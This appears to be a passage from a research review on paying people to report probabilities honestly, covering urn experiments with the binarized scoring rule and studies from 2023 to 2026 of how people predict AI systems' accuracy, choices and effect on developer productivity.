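| What students learned about the payment | All urns | 50% urns | Other urns | Moved towards 50% | Moved towards nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Full information and calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
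| Description only | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

With full information, only 15% of students reported the stated chance in every round, compared with 50% of those who saw no numbers. Most of the misreports were too large to be slips of the slider. They were off by 17 percentage points on average, and when Danz and colleagues ignored errors of up to five points, 40.6% of full-information reports were still wrong for urns with a stated chance other than 50%.

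### The pull towards 50%

A student who knows that an event has an 80% chance of happening lowers their overall chance of winning from 84% to 83% by moving the slider from 80% to 70%. The move still looks attractive because it reduces the chance of winning by only five points if the event happens, from 96% to 91%, and raises it by 15 points if the event doesn't happen, from 36% to 51%. But the event is four times as likely to happen as not, so the loss outweighs the gain. A similar move looks even better when beliefs are more extreme. If someone who is 99% sure reports 89%, their chance of winning falls only from 99.99% to 98.79% if the event happens and rises from 2% to 21% if it doesn't.

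The mistake also cost little money, since moving a guess by ten points lost about half a cent on average. One percentage point of the chance of winning an $8 prize is worth eight cents, and each guess had only a one-in-fifteen chance of counting for payment.

Some students said afterwards that they had done this on purpose. One had kept the first answers at 50% "because you get a 75% chance of getting the $8 anyways". Measured risk attitudes did not predict who misreported, which one would expect if the binarized rule had dealt with ordinary risk aversion and something else caused the misreporting. The rule still needs people to average the two chances correctly. The calculator did this for them, which removed the pull towards 50% but not the misreports.

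Danz and colleagues estimate from the differences between groups that 38% of the misreports for urns away from 50% came from the task itself, 25% from failing to combine the chances, and 37% from some other feature of the incentives. These shares are rough because calculating them requires assuming that each change to the instructions removed one cause without affecting the others.

Another 60 students started without numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning they had earned. Their misreports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two (p = 0.003). In the last two rounds, 27.5% of the reports for urns away from 50% had moved towards the nearer extreme and only 8.7% towards 50%. This doesn't fit Danz and colleagues' view that the rise confirms that knowing the incentives draws reports towards the centre. Students may have noticed that a more extreme report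 would have earned a better chance when the likelier urn came up. With only about 70 reports for urns away from 50%, it is hard to be sure.

### Two tests of a payment method

Danz and colleagues also offered the binarized rule's payments without asking for a forecast. In this experiment, 162 people chose among eleven pairs of lottery tickets. Each pair had a red ticket and a blue ticket, with the same chances of winning as the rule gives for a report of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Only one ticket in the pair would count, and participants knew whether the chance of it being the red one was 20% or 30%. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the red ticket's chance of counting was 20%, half chose a pair whose chances of winning were more equal than in the best pair, and a fifth chose a pair whose chances were less equal.

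The researchers propose two tests of behavioural incentive compatibility, the requirement that people do report truthfully when they know the payment:

1. Telling people more about the incentives should make their reports more truthful.
2. When people choose directly among the payments, most should choose the one that theory says is best for them.

They consider both tests weak, and the binarized rule fails both, while the quadratic rule paid in money fails the first. In an online version with 60 people per group, 39.2% of reports were false for urns whose odds weren't 50% when people saw the incentives, compared with 25.6% when they didn't. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular methods of belief elicitation discourage truthful reports.

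The first test matters more to anyone collecting forecasts. In the second, people chose among pairs of bare tickets with no advice on which was best, whereas forecasters are usually told that honest reporting is in their financial interest. A method could fail the second test and still produce honest reports from people who believe that advice.

### A study whose conclusion changed

Misreports matter most when they change what a study finds. In a experiment published in 2007 by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund, men chose to enter a tournament more often than equally able women, partly because the men were more confident of winning. Danz and colleagues repeated the experiment online with students in California, who added two-digit numbers for either a fixed rate per sum or a winner-takes-all prize among four people. The students then reported their chances of having ranked first, second,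 third and fourth, and the binarized rule gave them a chance at a $4 prize for these reports. Half saw how their reports affected their chances of winning the $4.

| | No numbers (74 students) | Full information (68 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Men's stated chance of ranking first, minus women's | 15 points | 4 points |
| Men's rate of entering the tournament, minus women's | 26 points | 36 points |
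| The same gap after adjusting for stated chances | 15 points | 38 points |

All these gaps are between men and women who performed equally well. The group without numbers reproduced the original findings. A researcher would have concluded from the group with numbers that men were no more confident than women, and that confidence did not help explain why men competed more often.

A simple model shows how a pull towards the centre could do this. Suppose a fraction α of people report the central value whatever they believe, and the rest report honestly. A true gap of δ between two groups then shrinks to (1 − α)δ in the reports. Researchers who use these reports to adjust for confidence will adjust too little and attribute part of the difference that confidence produced to other causes. Danz and colleagues tried to recover the missing gap from the distorted reports and could not.

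But the change in conclusions is less secure than the urn results. The weight on the centre, α, would have to be about 0.74 to shrink a gap of 15 points to 4, whereas the researchers' estimates with urns were 0.29 for chances of 20% and 80%, and 0.15 for 30% and 70%. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives p ≈ 0.16 for the difference between the two confidence gaps, so chance may account for some of it. The result without numbers has better support, because Recalde and Vesterlund found much the same in 2022 with 263 participants, who earned money simply for guessing their rank.

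The problem could affect many studies. Danz and colleagues reviewed earlier papers that used the binarized rule and found that most gave participants detailed information about the incentives. A company comparing reviewers' forecasts across two offices would therefore need to know what each office showed its reviewers on screen, even if both used the same payment formula.

### Listening to pairs agree on a number

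A wrong report doesn't show whether the person misreported deliberately or was confused. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel tried to distinguish the two by having students at Ohio State University answer in pairs. Partners had to submit the same number and could discuss it in a chat window, so anyone who wanted to misreport would probably have to suggest it in writing. Of the 307 students, 122 had a price list, 122 had the binarized rule, and 63 were told only that honesty paid. Each student answered eleven questions alone and the same eleven with a partner, for a possible $8 bonus.

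The researchers later tested 60 more students under the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration. The payment was again a chance of winning the prize. The instructions did not say which report was best.

The table shows the percentage of wrong answers to two easy questions: the chance of drawing red from a jar in which 12 of the 20 marbles are red, and the chance of heads in a coin flip.

| | Price list | Binarized rule | No numbers | Linear rule |
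|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jar, alone | 8.3 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| Jar, in pairs | 5.2 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Coin, alone | 8.5 | 15.2 | 6.3 | 20.3 |
| Coin, in pairs | 1.7 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |

These rates are far below those in Pittsburgh, and the chats contain few signs of strategy. Two people independently coded every conversation and found that pairs departed from a belief one partner had stated on 3 of 671 questions under the price list, 8 of 671 under the binarized rule, and none of 341 without numbers. In the lecture slides, Healy reports only one such pair under each of the two payments.

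Most wrong answers were honest mistakes. One pair gave a fair coin a 55% chance of landing heads, a compromise between 50% and 60%, after one of them insisted that heads was more likely. When students had to work out which of two jars a marble came from, more than half of the pairs were wrong under each method.

Some pairs experimented with the payment display, especially under the binarized rule and when they had no idea of the answer. One pair, asked about other students' knowledge of the capital of Australia, started at 90%, saw that the display showed a higher chance of winning at 100%, and reported 100%. They had looked only at the larger of the two chances. Their report moved away from 50%, as did most of the late misreports in the Pittsburgh group that learned from feedback.

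Under the linear rule, every pair reported 60% for the jar, although 100% would have paid better. One student who had evidently worked out the best strategy still agreed when a partner suggested an honest 30%. Healy and Kagel conclude that people are not very sensitive to these incentives and seem to dislike lying. The honest reports under the price list and the binarized rule are therefore weak evidence that those payments work, since people were nearly as honest under the linear rule, which rewarded exaggeration.

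Working in pairs also encourages honesty. Under the linear rule, a fifth of students working alone got the coin wrong, but no pair did. People may be reluctant to suggest a false report to a stranger, so the chats probably understate how often someone forecasting alone would consider making a false report.

### Why Pittsburgh and Ohio differ

The easy questions in Ohio had answers of 50% and 60%, where a pull towards the centre would change reports little or not at all. In Pittsburgh, full information made almost no difference to reports for the 50% urns (24.6% false, against 23.8% without numbers). It raised the rate of false reports at 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%. A low error rate at 60% in Ohio therefore doesn't contradict the Pittsburgh result.

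Healy and Kagel followed up with an online experiment based on the Pittsburgh task, with about 100 American adults in each of five groups. Two groups saw the details of the price list or the binarized rule on the screen where they answered, two read them only in the instructions, and one was told only that honesty paid. Healy and Kagel conclude that the Pittsburgh result is sensitive to the interface. They call their experiment a robustness test and ask people not to say that the original "doesn't replicate", because they changed several things at once.

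The slider may be part of the explanation. Participants in the follow-up typed a number, which makes it easier to enter exactly 80%. But every Pittsburgh group used the slider, including those without numbers, so the slider alone can't explain why full information doubled the misreports. The slider and the display together could explain it. The Pittsburgh screen showed the stated chance in small type and updated the chances of winning whenever the slider moved, which may have drawn participants' attention from the question to the payment.

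The follow-up also scaled the binarized rule so that it paid as much on average as the price list. In the question about Australia, a report of 90% under the scaled rule gave a 55% or 15% chance of winning, depending on the answer, instead of 99% or 19% without scaling. By the same formula, reporting 50% would have given about a 43% chance either way, which is less tempting than the guaranteed 75% that some Pittsburgh students chose. The two experiments also differed in their participants, illustrations and instructions, and nobody has yet varied these features one at a time.

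A different scoring formula would not remove the temptation. Healy and Kagel point out that under any proper rule, a forecaster who believes an outcome is 80% likely can report slightly less and gain four points if it doesn't happen for each point they lose if it does. At any other rate, 80% would not be the best report. The experimenter can only choose whether to display this trade-off. A price list doesn't display it, because in each row people make a simpler choice between two bets.

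There is little other evidence on whether the Pittsburgh result recurs. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This makes an error in the original analysis unlikely, but the reanalysis included no new participants. Lehmann (2025) registered a replication in which a planned 140 conference attendees would forecast UK National Lottery results, with or without information about the binarized rule. The registry entry, updated in November 2025, lists a final sample of eight and no results.

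### Paying people online

Online participants have less time and supervision than students in a laboratory, so the confusion caused by a complicated payment may outweigh the gain in honesty. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, paid 470 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in one of three ways. Some received a flat 20 cents for each part of the study. The others could win 40 cents per part, either under the binarized rule or under the version of the price list in which people state a number. All read that they could not gain by reporting anything other than their belief. Burdea and Woon gave few numerical details, with the Pittsburgh findings in mind.

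For events with known chances, such as rolls of a die, the three groups were equally accurate on average. Paying for accuracy helped only the less educated participants. This is not surprising, because under the binarized rule an error of ten points lowered a worker's expected earnings by less than a tenth of a cent.

The payments made more difference when workers had to judge how sure they were of political and historical facts, or how likely other people were to know them. Workers on a flat fee answered exactly 50% most often, and those under the binarized rule did so least often. A worwho answers 50% may have no idea, or may just want to finish. Burdea and Woon think the incentives got some people to form a belief instead of just answering 50%.

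The stated-number method was the hardest to understand. Workers answered 47% of the questions about it correctly at the first attempt, compared with 73% for the binarized rule and 72% for the flat fee. The questions differed between methods, but workers also rated this method the most difficult, at 3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the binarized rule and 2.4 for the flat fee. The price list relies on weaker assumptions about people's preferences, but that advantage matters little if they can't follow the instructions. Burdea and Woon did not show the list of choices or explain why honesty was best, so they tested the method in its least transparent form.

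Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that both incentive-compatible methods took people more time and effort than simply stating a belief, and that neither clearly improved accuracy. Errors were larger under the binarized rule than without incentives. According to the summary by 190researchblog, they were also larger under the stated-number method, but by less, and they were less systematic. People who were good with probabilities made smaller errors under the stated-number method, but not under the binarized rule. This suggests that a capable person can work out how to respond to the stated-number method, but that understanding the binarized rule doesn't help much, as was also found in Pittsburgh.

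These experiments give a company little reason to pay people for reporting probabilities they already know. The case for paying depends on questions that take thought, where the evidence is mostly about how often people answer 50%, only a rough sign of effort.

### How much to tell forecasters

The Pittsburgh results suggest telling forecasters that honesty pays but hiding the payment formula. Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with this because people are supposed to respond to the incentive itself, and those who can't see it are responding to the experimenter's word. In Burdea and Woon's experiment, workers on a flat fee heard much the same appeal for honesty as workers paid for accuracy. Both groups did equally well at reporting known probabilities, so the appeal may explain most of the honest reporting.

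That makes it important for the appeal to be true. A student in a laboratory usually has no other stake in the urn, but a reviewer whose bonus depends on an agent's success may earn more by distorting the forecast. If the company promised that reviewer that honesty paid best, it would be misleading them, and would lose the trust the method depends on once they noticed.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain. The Pittsburgh students who were shown, after each round, only the chance they had earned were misreporting as often as the full-information group within four rounds. A reviewer who makes forecasts every week and sees the resulting payments could learn the same way.

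A better compromise is to explain the payment in full but keep the running calculations off the screen where people answer. In Pittsburgh, students who read a description of the draw misreported 24.5% of the time, not significantly more than those who knew nothing about it (p = 0.61). Danz and colleagues acknowledge that the description probably did not improve students' understanding of the incentives much, but it let them check the claim if they wanted to. Healy and Kagel recommend explaining a price list in the instructions and telling people that the truth maximises their expected earnings. In the online toolbox, Healy suggests putting the details in an optional pop-up window and having people type a number in a box.

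The company should also test whether reviewers understand the payment rule. In Healy and Kagel's follow-up, 86% of participants passed a three-question test when the binarized rule's details were on the decision screen, 95% when the details were only in the instructions, and 98% when they were given no details. For the price list, 92% passed with the details on the screen and 90% with them in the instructions. The company could ask reviewers what someone who believes 80% should report, and which bet that person gets if the company picks row 70. Reviewers who can answer only the first question have learned the advice without the reason for it. Burdea and Woon also found that a third of their workers failed at least one question about the meaning of the probability scale, even after a second attempt, so the test should also cover the scale.

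More radically, Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision. If the company will use the agent only when a clean run is more than 80% likely, it could offer the reviewer a single choice between $10 if the agent finishes cleanly and an 80% chance of $10. A reviewer who believes a clean run is 70% likely and picks the agent lowers their chance of winning by ten percentage points, an expected loss of $1. Misreporting by ten points under the binarized rule, with the same prize, has an expected cost of 10 cents. The single choice is also easy to explain. But it doesn't distinguish a belief of 5% from one of 75%, and the company can't reuse the answer if it later changes its threshold.

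### From known chances to real uncertainty

Almost all the clear evidence of misreporting comes from questions whose answer is shown on the screen. Healy and Kagel note that such questions can make people suspicious. Someone who has just read that the chance is 20% may look for a trick when asked for it, and may answer wrongly because they distrust the experimenter. But the Pittsburgh groups all faced the same question, so suspicion doesn't easily explain why their answers differed so much.

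The later Pittsburgh reports, made after students had seen one or two balls, are closer to ordinary forecasts because students had to work out the answer. When the balls left some doubt about the urn, only 6.9% of these reports matched the correct calculation, so it is impossible to tell which ones were dishonest. Still, the display seems to have affected these stated beliefs too, since 11.6% of reports were exactly 50% with full information, compared with 2.9% without numbers.

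Burdea and Woon's workers, by contrast, gave fewer answers of 50% when they were paid for accuracy. The two results are compatible if payment encourages people to think and showing them how their chances change encourages caution. A researcher therefore can't judge a payment method by counting answers of 50%, because the count could fall when people think more and rise when they are more cautious.

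When a reviewer assesses an agent, how much effort they make may matter more than whether they shade their forecast. None of these experiments gave people an hour's worth of evidence to read, so they don't show whether a payment large enough to make a reviewer study an agent's logs would also make them report a more cautious forecast.

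## Experiments in which people predict AI systems, 2023 to 2026

Most of the experiments on payment methods used urns, dice or other people's choices. Since 2023, researchers have also asked people to predict what language models will get right, what they will choose and how much time they will save. Payments for accuracy ranged from nothing to $100. The models in these studies, such as ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old, so the results are weak evidence of what AI can do now. They are still useful evidence of how people reason about AI, provided that the question or the payment did not produce the result.

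Earlier researchers had asked whether explanations help people predict a system. *Capturing Humans’ Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 test in which people made better predictions when they were shown examples of how changing the input would change the output.

### Trivia scores

Kelly and colleagues had 203 American workers on Mechanical Turk answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and the score of another agent, which was either a person or an AI system. The researchers had picked language models whose accuracy on each topic roughly matched that of the people. Each worker received $7, plus up to $2 for accurate estimates of the other agent's scores.

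A third of the workers never learned the true scores. On average, they expected the AI system to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and the other person to beat them by 0.8. The others saw the true scores after each set, but after 16 sets they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions above equally accurate people. They also expected an AI system to be about equally good at everything. When a weak system did worse overall than they expected, they lowered their estimates on all four topics, even though they had been underestimating it on mathematics and video games.

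The bonus may reward workers for reporting either the mean of their belief or the score they think most likely, depending on how it converts errors into money. Suppose a worker thinks an AI system has a 60% chance of getting all 12 questions right and a 40% chance of getting only four right. The mean is 8.8, but the most likely score is 12. If people hold beliefs like this about AI more often than about other people, the payment rule could account for part of the 3.0-question lead.

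This explanation is much less plausible after 16 rounds of true scores, because by then few workers can still have expected all or nothing. The remaining 0.6 is therefore better evidence that people overrate AI systems relative to humans, though the effect is much smaller.

### School mathematics

For *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty as the percentage of adult participants who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 attempted each problem once and got 82% right. Online participants then tried ten problems themselves and stated, for each one, the probability that another solver had answered correctly. The other solver was ChatGPT for 911 participants and a randomly chosen person for 222, and neither group knew about the other.

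Participants could win 10 cents for each forecast under the binarized scoring rule. Dreyfuss and Raux knew that this rule can lead people to misreport, so they described it in intuitive terms and showed the details only if participants clicked a button. Each forecast concerned one attempt at one problem, so the payment elicited a single probability. The incentive was tiny, since a report 20 points from the participant's belief lowered expected earnings by less than half a cent.

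For each extra point of difficulty, participants lowered their estimate of the chance of success by 0.65 points for people and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Its success rate was around 80% at every level of difficulty, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. These errors largely cancelled out, so the average forecast, 80%, was almost exactly right.

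Dreyfuss and Raux describe ChatGPT's performance as unrelated to how difficult problems are for humans, and report a slope of −0.001 with a standard error of 0.001. The reported fit suggests that success was coded as 0 or 1 for this slope, whereas participants' beliefs were on a scale from 0 to 100. On the 0 to 100 scale, ChatGPT's slope would be about −0.1, with a standard error of about 0.1, so it may have done slightly worse on problems that are harder for humans. The participants' slope of −0.32 is still steeper by about two standard errors, which is good but not overwhelming evidence that they exaggerated the importance of difficulty.

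### Whether misreporting could explain the slopes

People sometimes shift their reports towards 50% when they see how the binarized rule pays. If these participants did so, the slopes of their reports would be flatter than those of their beliefs. One estimate of the weight on 50%, from the Pittsburgh urns, is 0.29. With that weight, the reported slopes of −0.65 and −0.32 would correspond to belief slopes of about −0.92 and −0.45, so participants would have relied on human difficulty even more than their reports suggest. The true weight was probably smaller, because participants had to click a button to see the payment details.

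The pull towards 50% can't explain why the slope was flatter for ChatGPT than for people. If the beliefs about both had the same slope, and only the reports about ChatGPT moved towards 50%, each of those reports would have to be about halfway between the belief and 50%. An average report of 80% would then imply an impossible average belief of 110%.

A more likely reason for the flatter slope is that forecasts can't go above 100%. Participants forecast exactly 100% for ChatGPT 43% of the time, compared with 14% of the time for other people. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is excellent at mathematics has little room to rate it higher on easy problems. Dreyfuss and Raux checked this among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, and found a slope of −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT. The check is weaker than it looks, because selecting participants for high forecasts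 also selects those who answered close to 100% for nearly everything, and their slopes are bound to be flat. Still, a slope half as steep does not show that participants relied half as much on human difficulty when they judged ChatGPT.

If people thought ChatGPT had the same chance of solving every problem, a distortion that depended only on their belief would affect every report equally. Their reports could fall as problems got harder only if the distortion grew with difficulty. This could have happened, because participants had just tried each problem themselves, and someone confused by a problem may report a chance closer to 50%. If everyone believed 82% throughout, reports that moved slightly more than halfway to 50% on the hardest problems would average 65%, which matches the actual average. This explanation doesn't fit the forecasts about other people, which fell well below 50%, to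 about 30%, on the hardest problems. For ChatGPT, the ten forecasts alone can't rule it out.

### What people infer from one answer

The updating test in the same experiment avoids this issue. Participants first gave a forecast for one very hard problem. They then saw whether the person or ChatGPT had solved a different problem, either easy or hard, and forecast the original one again. The prize for this part was 30 cents. Because the problem they were forecasting stayed the same, confusion about it can't explain why an easy example affected beliefs differently from a hard one.

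The test relies on a model of ability. Suppose a person is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong people solve 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and weak people solve 80% and 20%. If the person fails an easy problem, the chance that they are strong drops from 50% to 5%, but if they fail a hard one, it drops only to 33%. Solving an easy problem raises the chance to 55%, and solving a hard one raises it to 75%. People who apply this model to ChatGPT will treat easy failures and hard successes as especially informative about its ability. If ChatGPT's failures are unrelated to how difficult humans find a problem, people should ignore that difficulty when they interpret its failures and successes.

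Participants followed the model of ability after both successes and failures. According to the fitted slopes, seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem raised beliefs by about 13 points more than seeing it solve an easy one, and seeing it fail an easy problem lowered them by about five points more than seeing it fail a hard one. If the payment led participants to report beliefs closer to 50%, it would shrink both differences without reversing them, so it is unlikely to have produced this result. The evidence for failures is less secure because more participants misunderstood the task when they saw ChatGPT fail. Dreyfuss and Raux replaced these participants, so the groups that saw failures are more selected.

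Vafa and colleagues collected before-and-after judgements on a much larger scale, but report no payment for accuracy. Participants received a flat $2.50 for 15 pairs of judgements, which took about 12 minutes. The models were hypothetical and unnamed, so no particular model's answers could determine a bonus.

Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no change in belief. Leaving a forecast unchanged was the easiest response, so careless answers may have made people's inferences look rarer than they are. But careless answers can't explain why the wording of two questions helps predict whether people will change their minds. The researchers then trained a language model to find pairs likely to change beliefs and showed those more often, so the 18,972 judgements are not a random sample of how people generalise.

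Vafa and colleagues also found that more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them when mistakes have serious consequences. A model may correctly answer everything a weaker one can and more, yet still make more mistakes in use if people who see its successes then ask it questions it gets wrong. The researchers inferred this by combining their predictions of people's beliefs with the models' actual answers, and no participant made a forecast about GPT-4. The result also depends on reports near 100%, because someone who must avoid mistakes will use a model only when they are nearly certain it will answer correctly. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants reported 100% very readily even with a small payment, so a paid test with a named model would be most valuable here.

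Dreyfuss and Raux found some evidence that such inferences affect behaviour. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations in which a chatbot for parents had misunderstood a question. Every answer was equally useless, but half the parents saw mistakes that a person might reasonably make, and the others saw stranger ones. The stranger mistakes lowered beliefs in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. When the parents could choose a link to the chatbot or to articles, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others (p = 0.005). The choice had consequences for the parents, so this result doesn't depend on how honestly they reported their beliefs.

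How a system is presented also matters. In another of their experiments, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI system should do a task, and then made a final choice for each of two types of task. The AI system was better than the human at one type and worse at the other. When it had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants finally chose it for both types, compared with 15% when the same system appeared as a "black box" (p = 0.016). Forecasts from two studies may therefore differ because only one gave the system a name and a personality.

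### Streaks of success

People may also judge an AI system from a run of results. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people 24 sequences of eight results, each a success or a failure. Some participants learned that the results came from a language model predicting share prices, others from a person predicting them, and others from rolls of a die. All saw the same sequences and decided after each one whether to "count on" the next result being a success. One of the 24 decisions, drawn at random, paid £0.75 if it was right.

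This payment reveals only whether a participant's belief is above or below 50%. A participant whose belief rises from 55% to 95% gives the same answer both times, while one whose belief rises from 49% to 51% changes their answer.

Participants were more likely to count on a success after mostly successes than after mostly failures. The difference was 61 percentage points when they thought the results came from a person, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. The gap between people and AI is uncertain, because it is significant in a regression (p < 0.001) but not in a simple comparison (p ≈ 0.19). The regression allows participants to differ in how optimistic they are but not in how strongly they react to success, and this omission can make a difference between groups look more certain than it is.

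The difference between AI and dice is much clearer, but the participants who reacted less weren't obviously being more sensible. A roll counted as a success if it beat an unknown threshold that stayed the same throughout the sequence, so past successes were informative. If all six possible thresholds were equally likely, six successes in eight rolls would imply about a 70% chance of another. Participants should therefore have reacted strongly to the dice, but many didn't.

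When successes came late instead of early, participants were less likely to expect another success from the dice, as if a failure were due. The timing made almost no difference when they predicted AI or people. Everyone saw the same sequences and had the same payment, so neither can explain this contrast. However, the measure can't show how large the differences in belief were.

### Choices made on a user's behalf

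An AI system's choices often have no correct answer to guide people's predictions. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 Americans to make choices in nine economic problems, such as how much money to bet or give away. The participants then predicted an AI chatbot's average choice when acting for a human user in those problems and a tenth. They saw the chatbot's instructions but didn't know that it was GPT-4o. Each prediction within 10% of GPT-4o's average earned 10 cents.

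| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction | GPT-4o's choice | Middle of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 50 |
| The same, if the recipient gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 | 50 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 | 50 |
| Tokens bet, out of 200, on an even chance of 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 | 100 |
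| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57 | 51 | 10 | 50 |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess | 51 | 49 | 24 | 50 |

In all nine problems that participants had faced themselves, the average prediction was much closer to their own average choice than to GPT-4o's. He and colleagues score predictions on a scale where 0 means the prediction equals the human average and 1 means it equals GPT-4o's, and the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. The formula uses only distances, so a prediction can score above 0 even if it differs from the human average in the wrong direction. In the bet with a 35% chance, for example, the score was 0.15 even though participants thought that the chatbot would bet more than people did and it actually bet much less.

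A bonus for a close prediction rewards participants for choosing the interval they think most likely to contain the answer, not for reporting their mean estimate, and the intervals here differ in width. If "within 10%" means 10% of GPT-4o's average, a prediction of 50 earns the bonus when that average is between 45.5 and 55.6, but a prediction of 10 earns it only between 9.1 and 11.1. A participant with no idea of the answer therefore has an incentive to guess high. This incentive could have inflated predictions where GPT-4o chose low numbers, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Where GPT-4o gave away more than people did, it would have moved predictions closer to the truth, but participants still predicted too little, so the payment can't explain the whole pattern.

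A more serious alternative explanation is that participants guessed near the middle of the scale. In the last three problems in the table, people's own choices were close to the middle, so anyone who knew nothing about the chatbot and guessed the middle would have seemed to expect it to behave like a person. The problems about giving money away provide better evidence. In the first of these, a guess in the middle would have been almost exactly right, but participants predicted 32.

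Individual participants also expected the chatbot to choose as they did. Someone who gave away ten more tokens than average in the first problem predicted that the chatbot would give about 3.5 more. Participants had made their own choices first, so they may have repeated them from memory when predicting. To check this, He and colleagues also asked for a prediction about giving away 200 tokens, a problem participants had not faced themselves. People who had given more in the other problems still predicted that the chatbot would give more, whereas their bets explained little of the difference in predictions. They could not have been repeating an old answer to this problem, but they may have doubled their answer for 100 tokens. Asking half the participants for their predictions first would have tested that.

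### Opponents in a game

In experiments on games, researchers may have to infer a player's forecast from the player's own choice. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, 72 students chose numbers in groups of three, and the number closest to two-thirds of the group's average won £3. The students chose 29 on average against other people and 23 against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 (p = 0.004). The researchers asked them to forecast other people's choices but not the models', so readers can infer their beliefs about the models only from their numbers and written reasons.

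The students' numbers are very weak evidence of what they expected the models to do, because the prize did not depend on an accurate forecast. Both models chose 50, so a student playing against them won the entire prize with any whole number from 0 to 49. A student who correctly expected both models to choose 50 had no reason to prefer one of these numbers to another, and a student who chose 0 because they expected the models to reason perfectly won just as much.

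The order of the tasks is also a problem, because students always played the models after six games against people and a forecasting task. They may have chosen lower numbers partly because they had thought about the game for longer. A small prize for accurately forecasting the models' two numbers would have provided direct evidence of what students expected the models to choose, and playing the models first in half the sessions would have shown any effect of practice.

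### Time saved by AI tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 developers worked on 246 real programming tasks. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools, and METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the tools. The developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards, they still thought it had reduced their time by 20%.

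The developers were paid $150 an hour for their work, but nothing extra for accurate forecasts. Without a rule that rewards accuracy, a developer asked "how long would this take you?" may give either the average or the typical time. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI. With AI, it takes 40 minutes four times out of five, but 160 minutes when something goes wrong. The typical time is a third shorter, but the average is 64 minutes, or 7% longer. A developer who honestly gave the typical time would therefore forecast a saving, and could seem wrong about the direction when compared with the average.

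The results largely rule out this explanation for the trial. Tasks with AI took longer at nearly every point in the distribution, including the middle, so the typical time rose too. The developers' forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged the difference AI would make.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to forecast the result. Converted into time savings, the two groups' forecasts were 39% and 38%. Each expert was offered $50 × (1 − error²), with a minimum of zero, and for about a third of them the $50 was raised to $100. Without the minimum, this is a quadratic rule for the mean. The researchers acknowledge that the minimum makes the rule improper and say they chose it for simplicity.

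The experts forecast a ratio, the time without AI divided by the time with it. Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that the ratio will be 1.2 and a 20% chance that it will be 4. The mean is 1.76, but the payment stops falling once the error reaches 1. Forecasting 1.76 would therefore earn about $27 on average, compared with $40 for forecasting 1.2. This limit on the penalty encourages experts to ignore unlikely but very large speed-ups. That would have lowered their forecasts, so it can't explain why they were too optimistic.

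Converting a mean ratio to a time saving, by contrast, can overstate the saving an expert expects. If an expert thinks ratios of 1 and 3 are equally likely, the mean ratio is 2, which converts to a saving of 50%. But a ratio of 1 saves nothing and a ratio of 3 saves two-thirds of the time, so the expert's expected saving is 33%. Becker and colleagues note that the two quantities need not match. The experts may therefore have expected to save less than 38% or 39% of the time, but if they expected any saving on average, they were still wrong about the direction of the effect.

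The result applies to AI tools from early 2025. In a February update on a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for ten of the original developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For 47 new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it.

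The forecasts are hard to check because the tasks missing from the data are the ones for which developers expected AI to help most. For the tasks developers did submit, their forecasts seem somewhat informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks for which developers had forecast a substantial saving, compared with 6% overall.

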